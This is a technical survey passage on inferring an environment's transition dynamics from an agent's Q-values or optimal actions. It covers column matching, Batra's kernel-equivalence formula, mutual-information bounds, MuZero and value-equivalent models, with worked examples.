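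Letcher and colleagues recover the kernel by a method they call column matching. In their set-up, the agent receives the reward on arriving in a state, so an action's Q-value is r(s') + γV(s'), where s' is the one state the action leads to. The observer computes this number for every state and picks the state whose number is closest to Q(s,a). With several goals, each state has a column of numbers, one per goal, and the observer picks the state whose column has the smallest total difference from the action's Q-values. Column matching doesn't need the gradual adjustments of P-learning.

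With one goal, this is the same idea as inverting V, and the error bounds are nearly the same as well. Let Δ be the smallest difference between two columns, and suppose that the Q-values for each state and action are off by at most ε in total over all goals. In an environment with m actions, column matching finds every next state if

ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm)).

The action's own Q-values contribute an error of up to ε. The columns contribute up to γmε more, because they depend on the Q-values of all m actions in the next state, and the policy may weight those actions differently for each goal. The correct column is therefore within (1 + γm)ε of the action's Q-values, and any other column is at least Δ − (1 + γm)ε away.

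If the policy is the same for every goal, as it always is when there is only one, the tolerance improves to Δ / (2(1 + γ)). Adamczyk's bound can be rewritten as γδ / (2(1 + γ)), with an extra γ because his method divides the Q-value by γ before matching.

Letcher and colleagues also show that no method is guaranteed to succeed once ε reaches Δ/2. In their example, an action leads to one of two states whose values differ by Δ, and an estimate halfway between the two fits both equally well. With γ near 1 and one goal, column matching has no guarantee when ε is between about Δ/4 and Δ/2, but another method might succeed in that range.

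The theorem suggests that a designer can avoid ties by adding a random number from a continuous distribution to each state's reward. With probability 1, no two columns will then be equal, whatever the original reward was. The puddle in E is a hand-made version of this.

The amount of noise matters only when the values are approximate, because the gap between two formerly tied cells is about as large as the noise that separates them. If the puddle's penalty were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, E and W would differ by 0.0005, and the observer would need Q-values accurate to within about 0.0001.

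### One goal in FourRooms

Letcher and colleagues tested column matching on a trained agent in FourRooms, a standard 11 × 11 grid. Inner walls divide the grid into four 4 × 4 rooms connected by single-cell doorways, leaving 68 open cells. In the deterministic version, each of the four actions moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks it. The observer therefore has to identify the next state for each of 272 cell-action pairs.

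The agent was a neural network trained with a variant of deep Q-learning. Its reward was 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere, minus a random number between 0 and 1 drawn once for each cell at the start. These numbers were subtracted so that the goal would still have the highest reward.

With a single training goal, the extracted model had no errors after 8 million steps of experience, across 10 training runs with different random seeds. Planning with this model then produced optimal policies for two new tasks. Each task had a new target cell and one or two "unsafe" doorways that ended the episode with no reward, so the agent might need a detour it had never had reason to take.

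This is good evidence that the method works with learned values as well as exact ones. It is weaker evidence about ordinary mazes, because the noise was as large as the goal reward. Crossing an ordinary cell brought a penalty between 0 and 1, so the agent had to learn the path with the smallest total penalty, which may not be the shortest. Only the two variants with random movement included faint noise and the plain goal reward.

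### Optimal values for every reward

Turner's thesis also contains a theorem about recovering a deterministic environment from optimal values. Unlike the one-goal result, it assumes that the observer has V* for every reward function that gives each state a reward between 0 and 1, and knows which reward function goes with which V*. The discount factor is fixed, but the observer doesn't need to know it.

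The proof uses only n of these reward functions, one for each state. Each gives a reward of 1 in its own state and 0 everywhere else, and episodes never end. Suppose the reward is in state s. If any other states can reach s, the ones with the highest value are one step away, and their value is γ times that of s, so the ratio of the two values gives γ. If no other state can reach s but s leads back to itself, its value is 1/(1 − γ), which also gives γ. The observer can then list every state that leads to s in one step, and repeating this for all n states gives the full map of possible moves.

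The observer recovers the environment "up to isomorphism", which here means ignoring the names of states and actions and any duplicate actions. In the ring, the observer would learn that the agent can go from F to both E and W, but not which of these moves is "clockwise", since V* doesn't describe individual actions. An observer with Q-values would also know which move is "clockwise".

Turner gives two examples to show that the assumptions matter. In the first, γ is 0.5, and states A, B and C have values 1.5, 1 and 1.4. If A's reward is 1, A must lead to B, because 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If A's reward is 0.8, A must lead to C, because 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.5. An observer who knows the values but not A's reward can't tell whether A leads to B or C.

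In the second example, one action leads randomly to either of two states, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and other actions lead to each of these states with certainty. The random action is never strictly better than both of the certain ones, so V* is the same for every p under every reward. The Q-values would help identify p, because they include the value of the random action even though the agent has no reason to choose it.

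### Sparse goals, wrong rewards and random transitions

The one-goal theorem applies to almost every reward function, but designers often choose one that gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. An environment with n states has only n such functions, and a finite set of points has no volume, so the theorem can hold even if all of them are exceptions. In most mazes they are exceptions, because cells equidistant from the goal have tied values. Letcher and colleagues state that their conclusion doesn't carry over to these rewards.

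They prove a separate result for rewards that fade with distance from a goal point, following a bell curve. If the states have distinct positions in space, one such reward is enough for almost every position of the goal point. The exceptions can include the most natural choice, which is to put the goal point exactly on G. If the four cells of the ring are the corners of a square, E and W are then equally far from the goal point and still tie. Moving the goal point slightly towards one of them would normally break the tie.

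Even when the values all differ, the observer needs the right reward to infer where an action leads. Suppose an observer of the ring doesn't know about the puddle and assumes that actions in E have zero reward. Moving anticlockwise from E has a Q-value of 0.85, so the observer expects the next cell to have a value of 0.85 / 0.9 ≈ 0.944. The closest match is W, at 0.9, so the observer wrongly concludes that the action skips over the goal.

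The assumption of deterministic dynamics is harder to check from the Q-values. Both methods return a single next state for every action, even when the action can lead to several. If the transitions are random, the required value will often fall between the values of two states. With exact Q-values, this mismatch would show that the assumption is wrong, but with a trained agent it could just as well come from errors in the estimates.

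Sometimes there is no mismatch. In model 2 of the three-state environment, action x leads from B to A or C at random, but the average value of the next state equals B's value. An observer who assumes deterministic dynamics will wrongly conclude that x does nothing in B.

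## Optimal actions without values: one task, then every reward

Someone watching a robot can see its actions but not its expected return, and some learning methods produce a policy without estimating Q-values. Letcher and colleagues exclude agents trained this way from their results. An observer who has only the optimal actions must work from comparisons showing that the chosen action in each state was at least as good as the others.

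### What one policy rules out

A deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are only m^n such policies. With three states and two actions, there are eight. The kernels form a continuum, so a single policy can't identify the kernel in general.

In the three-state environment, suppose the observer knows the rewards, the discount factor and every row except the one for x in B. The observer then sees the agent choose x in B. Let x lead to A with probability p, to B with probability q and otherwise to C. If the agent always chooses x, the value of B satisfies V = 1 + ½(4p + qV), so V = (1 + 2p) / (1 − 0.5q). Choosing y earns 1.5, so x is optimal whenever

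2p + 0.75q ≥ 0.5.

The possible rows fill a triangle. The inequality rules out only the corner where x nearly always leads to C, leaving five-sixths of the area. An observer who knew Q* could narrow the possible rows to a line segment.

The observer would learn more from a tie. If both x and y were optimal in B, the inequality would become an equation, and the candidates would again lie on a line segment. An informative tie lowers the dimension of the set of candidate kernels, whereas a strict preference only rules out part of the set. But the observer can't detect a tie if the agent always picks the same action.

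Knowing how much worse the rejected actions are can narrow the possible dynamics further. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) study records of a near-optimal expert, such as a clinician treating low blood pressure in intensive care. They assume that every action the expert avoids is at least ε worse than every action the expert uses, and that the actions used in the same state are within ε of each other. In the three-state environment, a margin of 0.25 would reduce the remaining area from 83% of the triangle to 68%. A margin of 0.5, the true difference between x and y, would reduce it to half the triangle. The edge of that half is the line segment that Q* gives.

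Benac and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many kernels fit even with these margins. Their records also include the next state after each action, so they can estimate the rows for the expert's usual actions by counting. The inequalities add information about the actions the expert avoids, which have no counts. The method then samples kernels that satisfy all the inequalities. The sample shows how uncertain the dynamics remain and helps predict whether the learned dynamics will work for a new reward.

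An agent that randomises as Cao and colleagues assume would also reveal the sizes of the differences, through how often it chooses each action.

**Finding a kernel that fits.** With several unknown rows, it can be hard to find even one kernel that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the row for y in B is also unknown, and y leads to A with probability p' and to B with probability q'. Then x is optimal when

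(1.5 + 2p')(1 − 0.5q) ≤ (1 + 2p)(1 − 0.5q').

The unknown probabilities now multiply each other. Ghatrani and Ghate describe the general problem as bilinear and nonconvex, so even if two kernels fit, their average may not.

In the three-state environment, x can be optimal under two kernels but not under their average. Under one kernel, x stays in B, while y leads to B or C with equal probability. Under the other, x leads to A with probability 1/4 and otherwise to C, while y always leads to C. In both, x and y tie, so x is optimal. Under their average, y is worth about 1.71 and x only about 1.68. If instead the kernel is known and the reward is not, the optimality conditions are linear in the reward, so any average of two rewards that fit also fits.

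### How much information one policy carries

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an optimal policy reveals about the transition kernel. They assume an observer who initially considers all kernels equally likely and knows the reward, which depends only on the state and isn't constant. Learning the optimal deterministic policy then always gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the kernel, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

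The proof first shows that almost every kernel has a single optimal policy. The difference between two policies' returns is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a type that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where the returns differ, so the function is not zero everywhere.

They then show that every policy is optimal for an equal share of the kernels. For any two policies, swapping the rows of the two actions they choose in each state where they disagree gives a new environment, in which the second policy moves exactly as the first did in the old one. It also earns the same return, because the reward depends only on the state. Swapping rows doesn't change volumes, so the two policies are optimal for equal volumes of kernels. The space therefore splits into m^n equal parts, and an observer who sees the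 policy learns which part contains the true kernel.

In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the policy conveys 200 bits, which leaves one part in 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, of the space of possible kernels. But that part has all 39,600 dimensions of the original space, and specifying a kernel exactly would generally take infinitely many bits.

A deterministic policy can convey at most n log₂ m bits on average, because there are only m^n such policies. It may convey less if rewards depend on the action. In the three-state environment, swapping the rows for x and y would not swap their immediate rewards, which differ, so the two actions no longer have equal shares. If all rows for x in B are equally likely, seeing x chosen provides 0.26 bits about that row. Seeing y chosen provides 2.6 bits but has a probability of only one-sixth. The average is 0.65 bits, compared with 1 bit per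 state in the result for state rewards.

In the extreme case where action y has reward 10 and action x has reward 0 in every state, y is optimal under every kernel, so the optimal policy carries no information about the dynamics. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions to future work.

The figure also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. It still holds if some kernels are more likely than others, as long as relabelling the actions doesn't change their probabilities. An observer who already expects "forward" to move the robot forward doesn't meet this condition.

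### From preferences to advantages

An observer who sees the agent act on many tasks in the same environment can find the point where its preference switches. Suppose the reward for y in B gradually rises from 1.5 while everything else stays the same. Under both model 1 and model 2, the agent switches from x to y when the reward passes 2. The observer can infer, without seeing any values, that y was originally 0.5 worse than x.

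The same method can measure any advantage. We choose a policy π, keep the rewards for its actions, and make the rewards for all other actions so low that π is optimal. This doesn't affect the values of π, because π never takes those actions. We then raise the reward for one other action, a in state s, until a is also optimal. The original advantage A^π(s,a) is the original r(s,a) minus the reward at which this happens. If it happens at 0.5 above the original reward, for example, the advantage was −0.5.

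An observer who knows the optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) can therefore calculate how good every action is relative to every policy. Batra proves that even this generally doesn't determine the kernel, and gives a formula for all the kernels that remain. Two kernels P and Q have the same optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) exactly when

Q_{s,a} = (P_{s,a} + (1/γ) e_sᵀ (L − I)) L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here Q is a second transition kernel, not a table of Q-values. P_{s,a} and Q_{s,a} are the two kernels' rows for action a in state s. The row vector e_sᵀ has a 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. L is an invertible n × n matrix whose rows each sum to 1, a condition that Batra writes as L**1** = **1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Its entries can be negative.

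The same L must work for every row. Each new row sums to 1, but its entries can be negative, so only some choices of L give valid kernels.

Rearranging the formula shows why it preserves advantages:

γQ_{s,a} − e_sᵀ = (γP_{s,a} − e_sᵀ) L⁻¹

The advantage of an action under P is r(s,a) + (γP_{s,a} − e_sᵀ)V, where V lists the policy's value in each state. Under Q, the values become LV and the bracketed term is multiplied by L⁻¹. These changes cancel, so the advantage is the same under P and Q.

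Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, use the same expression to adjust the reward, whereas Batra keeps the reward fixed and adjusts the kernel. Mustafin and colleagues write the advantage as the product of an "action vector", which contains the reward and transition probabilities, and a "policy vector", which contains the values. Their adjustment is a form of potential shaping and leaves the kernel unchanged.

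### The proof

Showing that the formula preserves the optimal actions is the easier direction. If every action has the same advantage under P and Q, and no action can improve on a policy under P, then none can under Q either.

For the other direction, Batra starts with rewards that make every action optimal. Choose any list of values v, one for each state, and define

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

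Under P, each action's immediate reward plus its discounted expected next value now equals v(s). All actions therefore tie, and v is the optimal value function. This construction applies Mustafin and colleagues' adjustment to an environment where all rewards were originally zero.

If P and Q always have the same optimal actions, every action must also be optimal under Q for this reward. The optimal values under Q may be different, so call them w. Since no action is ever a mistake, every policy achieves v under P and w under Q. For a policy π, let P^π and Q^π be the matrices of transition probabilities when the agent follows π. The Bellman equations for the two kernels then give

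(I − γQ^π) w = (I − γP^π) v.

Both sides equal the rewards that π collects. Solving this equation for any one policy gives w = Lv, where

L = (I − γQ^π)⁻¹ (I − γP^π).

Every policy has the same v and w, so every policy must give the same L. Writing out the equation row by row gives Batra's formula.

Each row of L must sum to 1, as the case of constant values shows. If v is 1 in every state, the reward is 1 − γ for every action, and an agent that always receives this reward has a value of 1 under any kernel. L must therefore map the vector of ones to itself.

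The proof relies on ties, which an observer may never see, but Batra shows that the observer doesn't need to see them. Adding a small bonus ε to every action that a policy takes lowers the advantage of every other action by exactly ε. If the policy was tied for best, it becomes the only optimal one. Rewards that produce ties are therefore limits of rewards that don't, and the unique optimal actions for all the tie-free rewards determine where the ties occur.

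### Two kernels that always recommend the same actions

Batra's example has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 4/5, and a matrix L with rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). L relates the following two kernels, where each pair lists the probabilities of moving to state 0 and state 1.

| State | Action | Row under P | Row under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 0 | b | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
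| 1 | a | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | b | (0.13, 0.87) | (0.2, 0.8) |

For action a in state 0, the formula uses the first row of L − I, which is (0.1, −0.1). Dividing by 0.8 gives (0.125, −0.125), and adding this to (0.3, 0.7) gives (0.425, 0.575). The inverse of L has rows (8/9, 1/9) and (−2/9, 11/9), so multiplying by it gives (0.25, 0.75).

The choice between actions depends on how much their chances of reaching the better state differ and on how much better that state is. In state 0, the two actions' probabilities of staying there differ by 0.45 under P and 0.5 under Q. In state 1, their probabilities of moving to state 0 differ by 0.27 under P and 0.3 under Q. Both differences are 10/9 times as large under Q, but L makes the difference in value between the two states 9/10 as large, so the comparison between actions is unchanged.

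Suppose the reward is 7.2 per step in state 0 and zero in state 1, whatever the action. The optimal policy under both kernels is b in state 0 and a in state 1. The optimal values of states 0 and 1 are 26 and 16 under P, and 27 and 18 under Q. Under both kernels, the advantage is −3.6 for a in state 0 and −2.16 for b in state 1.

The kernels still make different predictions. An agent following the best policy spends about 62% of its time in state 0 under P and 67% under Q. The Q-values for this one reward would also distinguish the kernels. They would determine the whole kernel, because there are only two states and the states have different values. In this environment, a single table of Q-values is more informative about the dynamics than the optimal actions for every reward r(s,a).

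**A different discount factor.** These two kernels have the same optimal actions for every reward only when γ is 0.8. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the reward is 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1. Choosing a in state 0 then has an advantage of about −0.273 under P and −0.286 under Q, so a bonus of 0.28 for that action would make it optimal under P but not under Q. Changing the discount factor therefore allows an observer who has only optimal actions to tell the two kernels apart, although it didn't help an observer with Q-values for one goal in the ring of four cells.

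### How many kernels remain

Near a kernel whose transition probabilities are all positive, the kernels that give the same optimal actions for every r(s,a) form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions. The full space of kernels has mn(n − 1). The family's dimension equals the number of free entries in L, which has n² entries and n rows that must each sum to 1. In the two-state example, the family has 2 of the 4 dimensions. With 100 states and 4 actions, it has 9,900 of the 39,600.

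Every additional action adds n(n − 1) dimensions to the space of kernels but none to the family, so the family's share of the dimensions is 1/m. Batra cautions that this ratio compares only dimensions and doesn't mean the observations retain a fraction 1/m of the statistical information about the kernel. With one action per state, there are no choices to observe, so every dimension remains.

The rows that a single policy uses also contain n(n − 1) free probabilities. An observer who knows the optimal actions for every reward can therefore recover the full dynamics by watching the agent follow one policy and recording where it goes. Given those n rows, the formula in the proof yields the matrix L, which determines all the other rows. In the two-state example, the observer only needs to measure where b leads from state 0 and where a leads from state 1.

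**Kernels with no alternatives.** The count applies when every transition has a positive probability. In many mazes, most transitions are impossible, and Batra's formula then allows far fewer alternatives, sometimes none. Write L⁻¹ as I + H, where each row of H sums to 0. If action a never leads from s to some state z, its new probability of leading there is

Σ P(s'|s,a) H(s',z) − H(s,z)/γ.

H(s,z) can't be negative. If it is positive, some possible next state s' has an H(s',z) at least 1/γ times as large. The same applies to s', and so on. If the agent can avoid entering z forever, it can pass through states where H keeps growing. That is impossible with finitely many states, so H(s,z) must be zero.

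If, for every state, the agent can avoid entering it forever from any starting point, H has no positive entries. Because its rows sum to 0, H must then be zero, and the true kernel is the only candidate. The ring of four cells meets this condition if the episode continues after G, because the agent can always move back and forth between two cells other than the one it is avoiding. In that version of the ring, the Q-values for a single goal left 16 deterministic kernels possible, while the optimal actions for every r(s,a) leave only one, even if the observer doesn't assume that the dynamics are deterministic.

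If the agent had a tiny chance of slipping to any cell, alternative kernels would reappear, but all would be close to the true one.

The three-state environment doesn't meet the condition, because an agent in A can't leave. Under model 1, no other state leads to A, and both actions in A have the same effect, so where the agent goes after acting in A never affects which action is optimal. A kernel in which both actions in A lead to C would produce the same optimal actions as model 1 for every reward r(s,a).

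### Rewards for states and for transitions

The form of the reward determines which comparisons the observer can create. A reward r(s,a) can favour an action directly, as the bonuses above did. A reward r(s) can favour an action only through the states that action leads to, while a reward r(s,a,s') can depend on both the action and the next state.

Batra gives a two-state example in which knowing the optimal actions for every state reward reveals very little about the dynamics. The table shows each action's probability of leading to state 1.

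| State | Action | Under P | Under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | a | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both states and under both kernels, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1. If state 1 has the higher reward, it also has the higher value, so b is the best action everywhere. If state 0 has the higher reward, a is best everywhere. If the rewards are equal, all actions tie.

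The same argument works for any kernel where b is more likely than the other action to lead to state 1, whichever state the agent starts in. These kernels fill a quarter of the kernel space and form a four-dimensional set, like the space itself. According to Harwood and colleagues' formula, one state reward conveys 2 bits in this environment, which is exactly enough to identify that quarter, and the other state rewards add no further information.

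A reward that also depends on the action can distinguish P from Q. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 in state 1, choosing a in state 0 has an advantage of about −0.30 under P but only −0.08 under Q. A bonus of 0.1 for this action makes it optimal under Q but not under P. Batra proves that such a difference exists without calculating any values. If a matrix L related P and Q, the differences between the two actions' rows would have to change by the same factor in both states, but matching P's differences requires multiplying Q's by 4 in state 0 and by 2/3 in state 1.

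In general, two kernels give the same optimal actions for all state rewards exactly when each policy is optimal for the same set of rewards under both. There are finitely many policies, and a finite list of linear inequalities describes each set of rewards, so an observer can check whether two given kernels are equivalent. Batra leaves open whether a formula generates all the equivalent kernels, as one does for r(s,a).

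**Transition rewards.** A reward that depends on the next state can make the optimal actions depend directly on a transition row. In the first pair of kernels, action a in state 0 has row (0.3, 0.7) under P and (0.25, 0.75) under Q. If this action earns a reward of 7 when it leads to state 0 and −3 when it leads to state 1, and all other rewards are zero, its expected reward is 0 under P and −0.5 under Q. Both actions in state 0 are then optimal under P, but only b is optimal under Q.

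A suitable payoff can separate any two different rows in this way, so the observer can identify every row in a state with at least two actions. Richens and colleagues also use outcome-based goals to extract approximate transition probabilities from a policy. Under these goals, the agent's best first action depends on how often a chosen transition is likely to occur.

If a state has only one action, the observer can test its row only through choices made in other states. Suppose u is such a state, and its action has an expected payoff of 0 under one kernel and 1 under the other. Under the second kernel, the agent effectively receives a reward for each visit to u. Some action in another state is then worse than an alternative, unless the choice of action never affects the expected discounted number of visits to u. The row for u can remain hidden only in that exceptional case.

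Batra illustrates the exception with two states. State 0 has two actions, and each leads to either state with probability 1/2. State 1 has a single action, which always leads to state 0 under one kernel but leads to either state with probability 1/2 under the other. Because the two actions in state 0 have the same transition probabilities, the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards and not on the transitions or rewards in state 1.

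If at least one state has two or more actions, the optimal actions for all transition rewards identify almost every kernel whose probabilities are all positive.

| Form of the reward | What all the optimal actions determine | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | The set of state rewards for which each policy is optimal | Sometimes every dimension of the kernel |
| r(s,a) | Every advantage, for every policy and reward | The matrix L, with n(n − 1) dimensions near a positive kernel |
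| r(s,a,s') | Every row in states with at least two actions | Some rows in states with one action |

### Finitely many tasks

No one can observe an agent under every possible reward. A strict preference does not change if the change in the kernel is sufficiently small, so if the observer has seen only strict preferences in finitely many tasks, the candidate kernels still include a region with all mn(n − 1) dimensions. Narrowing them to the lower-dimensional family in Batra's theorem requires infinitely many tasks.

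A few well-chosen tasks could still narrow the range considerably. In the three-state environment with one unknown row, an observer who has seen the agent choose x knows that x is between 0 and 1.5 better than y. Each new task could use a reward for y that puts the switching point halfway through the remaining range. Ten such tasks would narrow the difference to a range about 0.0015 wide. The possible rows for x would then form a thin strip around a line segment. Shortening the strip would require other changes, such as a different reward in A.

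Batra leaves open how much of the ambiguity a finite set of rewards can remove, including when the observer chooses each reward after seeing the previous results. Batra also leaves this question open for rewards that a designer can vary only through a few features, such as distance travelled and energy used. With such rewards, the observer may be unable to make the comparison that would distinguish two kernels.

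The theorem also requires exact data. It doesn't bound how far the inferred kernel could be from the true one if the agent sometimes chooses a slightly worse action, or if the observer knows the switching points only approximately.

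## MuZero and value-equivalent models: planning well with the wrong dynamics

An agent can learn a model of its environment without identifying the true dynamics. MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model and plans with it, but its training does not require the model to predict the next board position or screen image. Many models can satisfy the training objective equally well, and some of them misdescribe the environment but still lead to the best choices.

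### How MuZero trains and uses its model

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the exact rules of the game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), replaced the rules with three learned functions. The representation function turns past observations, such as recent Atari screens, into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function estimates a policy and a value from any hidden state.

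To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search inside this model. The search starts from the hidden state for the current position and repeatedly extends a tree of possible action sequences. It favours actions that have a high estimated value, that have a high probability under the predicted policy, or that it has rarely tried. MuZero then usually plays one of the moves from the current position that the search visited most often.

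MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. It encodes the starting point of each stretch and feeds the model the next five actions. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the predicted policy with the search's visit counts, and the predicted value with a target. That target is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The loss is the sum of these three errors and a penalty on large network weights. It has no term for observations, and the hidden states need not correspond to states of the environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

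In the three-state environment, suppose MuZero learns from an agent that starts in B and always chooses x. Under both models, the agent's reward averages 1 and the value of its state averages 2 at every step, but these quantities vary only under model 2. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, and the average is the best prediction under the squared-error loss that MuZero uses in board games. The same learned model, which predicts a reward of 1 and a value of 2 at every step, therefore fits both environments.

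Data in which the agent sometimes chose y after x would distinguish model 1 from model 2, because y would then earn 1.5 under model 1 and an average of 1 under model 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 extension of MuZero that adds a chance node between the action and the next state, so the model can represent several outcomes.

MuZero played very well without predicting observations. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median human-normalised score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent.

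### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update for a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number:

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The update is the expected reward from one step of π plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state. Two models, each consisting of a reward and a kernel, are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

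Models 1 and 2 are value equivalent for all policies and the single function V* = (4, 2, 0), because x leads to an average value of 2 in both. They are not equivalent for the function (1, 0, 0), whose average is the probability of reaching A. For x in B, that probability is 0 under model 1 and 1/2 under model 2.

Adding policies or functions never enlarges the class of equivalent models, since a model that matches on the larger sets also matches on the smaller ones. The true model always stays in the class. An addition may also leave the class unchanged. If the reward is known, a model that gives the right averages for two functions also gives the right average for any weighted sum of them. Similarly, a model that is right about always choosing x and about always choosing y is right about every mixture of the two.

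Grimm and colleagues use this linearity to bound the size of the class. Take n states, m actions, k linearly independent functions and j policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state. With a known reward, the set of equivalent kernels has dimension at most n(nm − jk). For 100 states, 4 actions and 4 such policies, this bound is 100(400 − 4k). One of the k functions can be a constant, which every kernel averages correctly because its rows sum to 1. Adding V* makes k = 2 and the bound 39,200, the same number of dimensions that one Q-table left undetermined.

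The class of value-equivalent models shrinks to the true kernel when the policies cover every action in every state and the functions span all functions of the state. With m actions, m policies are enough, each always taking a different action. With n states, n linearly independent functions are enough, such as V*, (1, 0, 0) and a constant in the three-state environment. If the agent's model class doesn't include the true model, it contains no value-equivalent model for these policies and functions.

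Grimm and colleagues also state this result for an unknown reward, but their proof has a gap in that case. With two states, the functions (1, 0) and (2, 1) span all functions but differ only by a constant. A model could therefore raise the probability of moving to the first state by 0.1 and lower the reward by 0.1γ without changing either function's update. Adding the zero function closes the gap, because its update is the reward itself.

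### Comparison with maximum likelihood

The usual way to learn a kernel is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this finds the true kernel. A simpler model has to get some probabilities wrong, and maximum likelihood doesn't weight those errors by how much they harm decisions.

Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states. Entering state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1, the agent chooses between actions a and b. The learned models must give states 1 and 3 the same probability after either action, but the true dynamics do this only for b. Each row below lists the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3.

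| Model | Row for a | Row for b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | a |
| Maximum likelihood | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | b |
| Fitted for value equivalence | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | a |

The agent gets the most reward by staying in state 1 as often as possible. Maximum likelihood matches a's probability of leading to state 2 exactly, but this leaves a probability of only 0.3 for state 1, so b looks better. The third model is fitted to match the average of a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. It can't reach the true value of 0.6 for a, but its estimate of 0.5 is high enough to make a the preferred action. If p is the true probability of staying in state 1, the long-run reward per step is 1/(2 − p), or about 0.71 for a and 0.63 for b.

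The third model is very inaccurate about where a leads. It assigns probability 0 to state 2, which follows 40% of the time, and probability 1/2 to state 3, which never follows. A single observed move to state 2 would reduce the model's likelihood to zero.

Grimm and colleagues also compared the two methods in a 68-state Four Rooms grid and in Catch, a 250-state game in which a paddle intercepts a falling ball. They gave both methods a million transitions from random play. To limit a model's capacity, they made every row of its transition matrix for a given action a mixture of the same few distributions. Value-equivalent models fitted to the value functions of random policies led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models in every comparison they show, and the advantage was greatest under the tightest limits. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, neural-network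 models fitted for value equivalence also largely outperformed maximum-likelihood ones. These results show an advantage for value equivalence only when a model can't represent the environment fully.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski had already proposed fitting a model to its later use. Their method, value-aware model learning, minimises the worst error in the Bellman update over a family of possible value functions. A later version by Farahmand replaces that family with the agent's current value estimate. This work concentrates on how to fit such a model and how large its errors can be, while Grimm and colleagues ask which models would fit perfectly.

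### Proper value equivalence

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the definition of value equivalence. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. The model's Bellman update for each policy only has to be correct when applied to that policy's own value function, not to another policy's.

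In the three-state environment, models 1 and 2 are properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, because under both, B is worth 2 if the agent always chooses x there and 1.5 if it always chooses y. The original definition would distinguish them if it included (4, 1.5, 0), the value function of a policy that chooses y in B, because the average of that function after x is 1.5 under model 1 and 2 under model 2. But no deterministic policy that chooses x in B has that value function.

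A policy that randomises can distinguish the two models. If the agent chooses x or y with equal probability whenever it is in B, then B is worth about 1.67 under model 1 and 1.75 under model 2. The values differ because an agent that picks x stays in B and must choose again under model 1, but leaves B under model 2. Grimm and colleagues use a similar example to show that more models can match the values of all deterministic policies than can match the values of all policies.

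If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, then its best deterministic policy is also optimal in the environment. Otherwise, some other deterministic policy would have a higher value in at least one state of the environment. It would have the same higher value in the model, so the first policy could not be the model's best. This guarantee no longer holds if even one deterministic policy is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

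Matching only the optimal values is a weaker condition. In the ring of four cells, swapping F's two actions left every optimal Q-value unchanged. But an agent that always moves clockwise from F reaches the goal in the true ring, while under the swapped kernel it goes back and forth between F and E forever. The swapped kernel is therefore not properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies.

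Several models can satisfy proper value equivalence even when the policy set includes every policy. Suppose we split C into two identical states, C1 and C2. Both are worth 0 under every policy, so the values are the same however y divides its probability between them. Under the original definition, a function that differs between C1 and C2 could distinguish kernels that divide this probability differently, but no policy has such a value function.

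Grimm and colleagues generalise this to states with an irrelevant part, such as the background of an image. If no policy in the set has values that depend on the background, a model can give the background any dynamics. This condition is stricter than it sounds, because the set may include a policy that turns left whenever the background is blue, and that policy's value may well depend on how the background changes.

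A model can also compensate for wrong transitions with wrong rewards. In one example, an agent with a single action moves round a ring and collects a different reward in each state. In the alternative model, every state leads only to itself and gives a reward of 1 − γ times its true value, so all the values are still correct.

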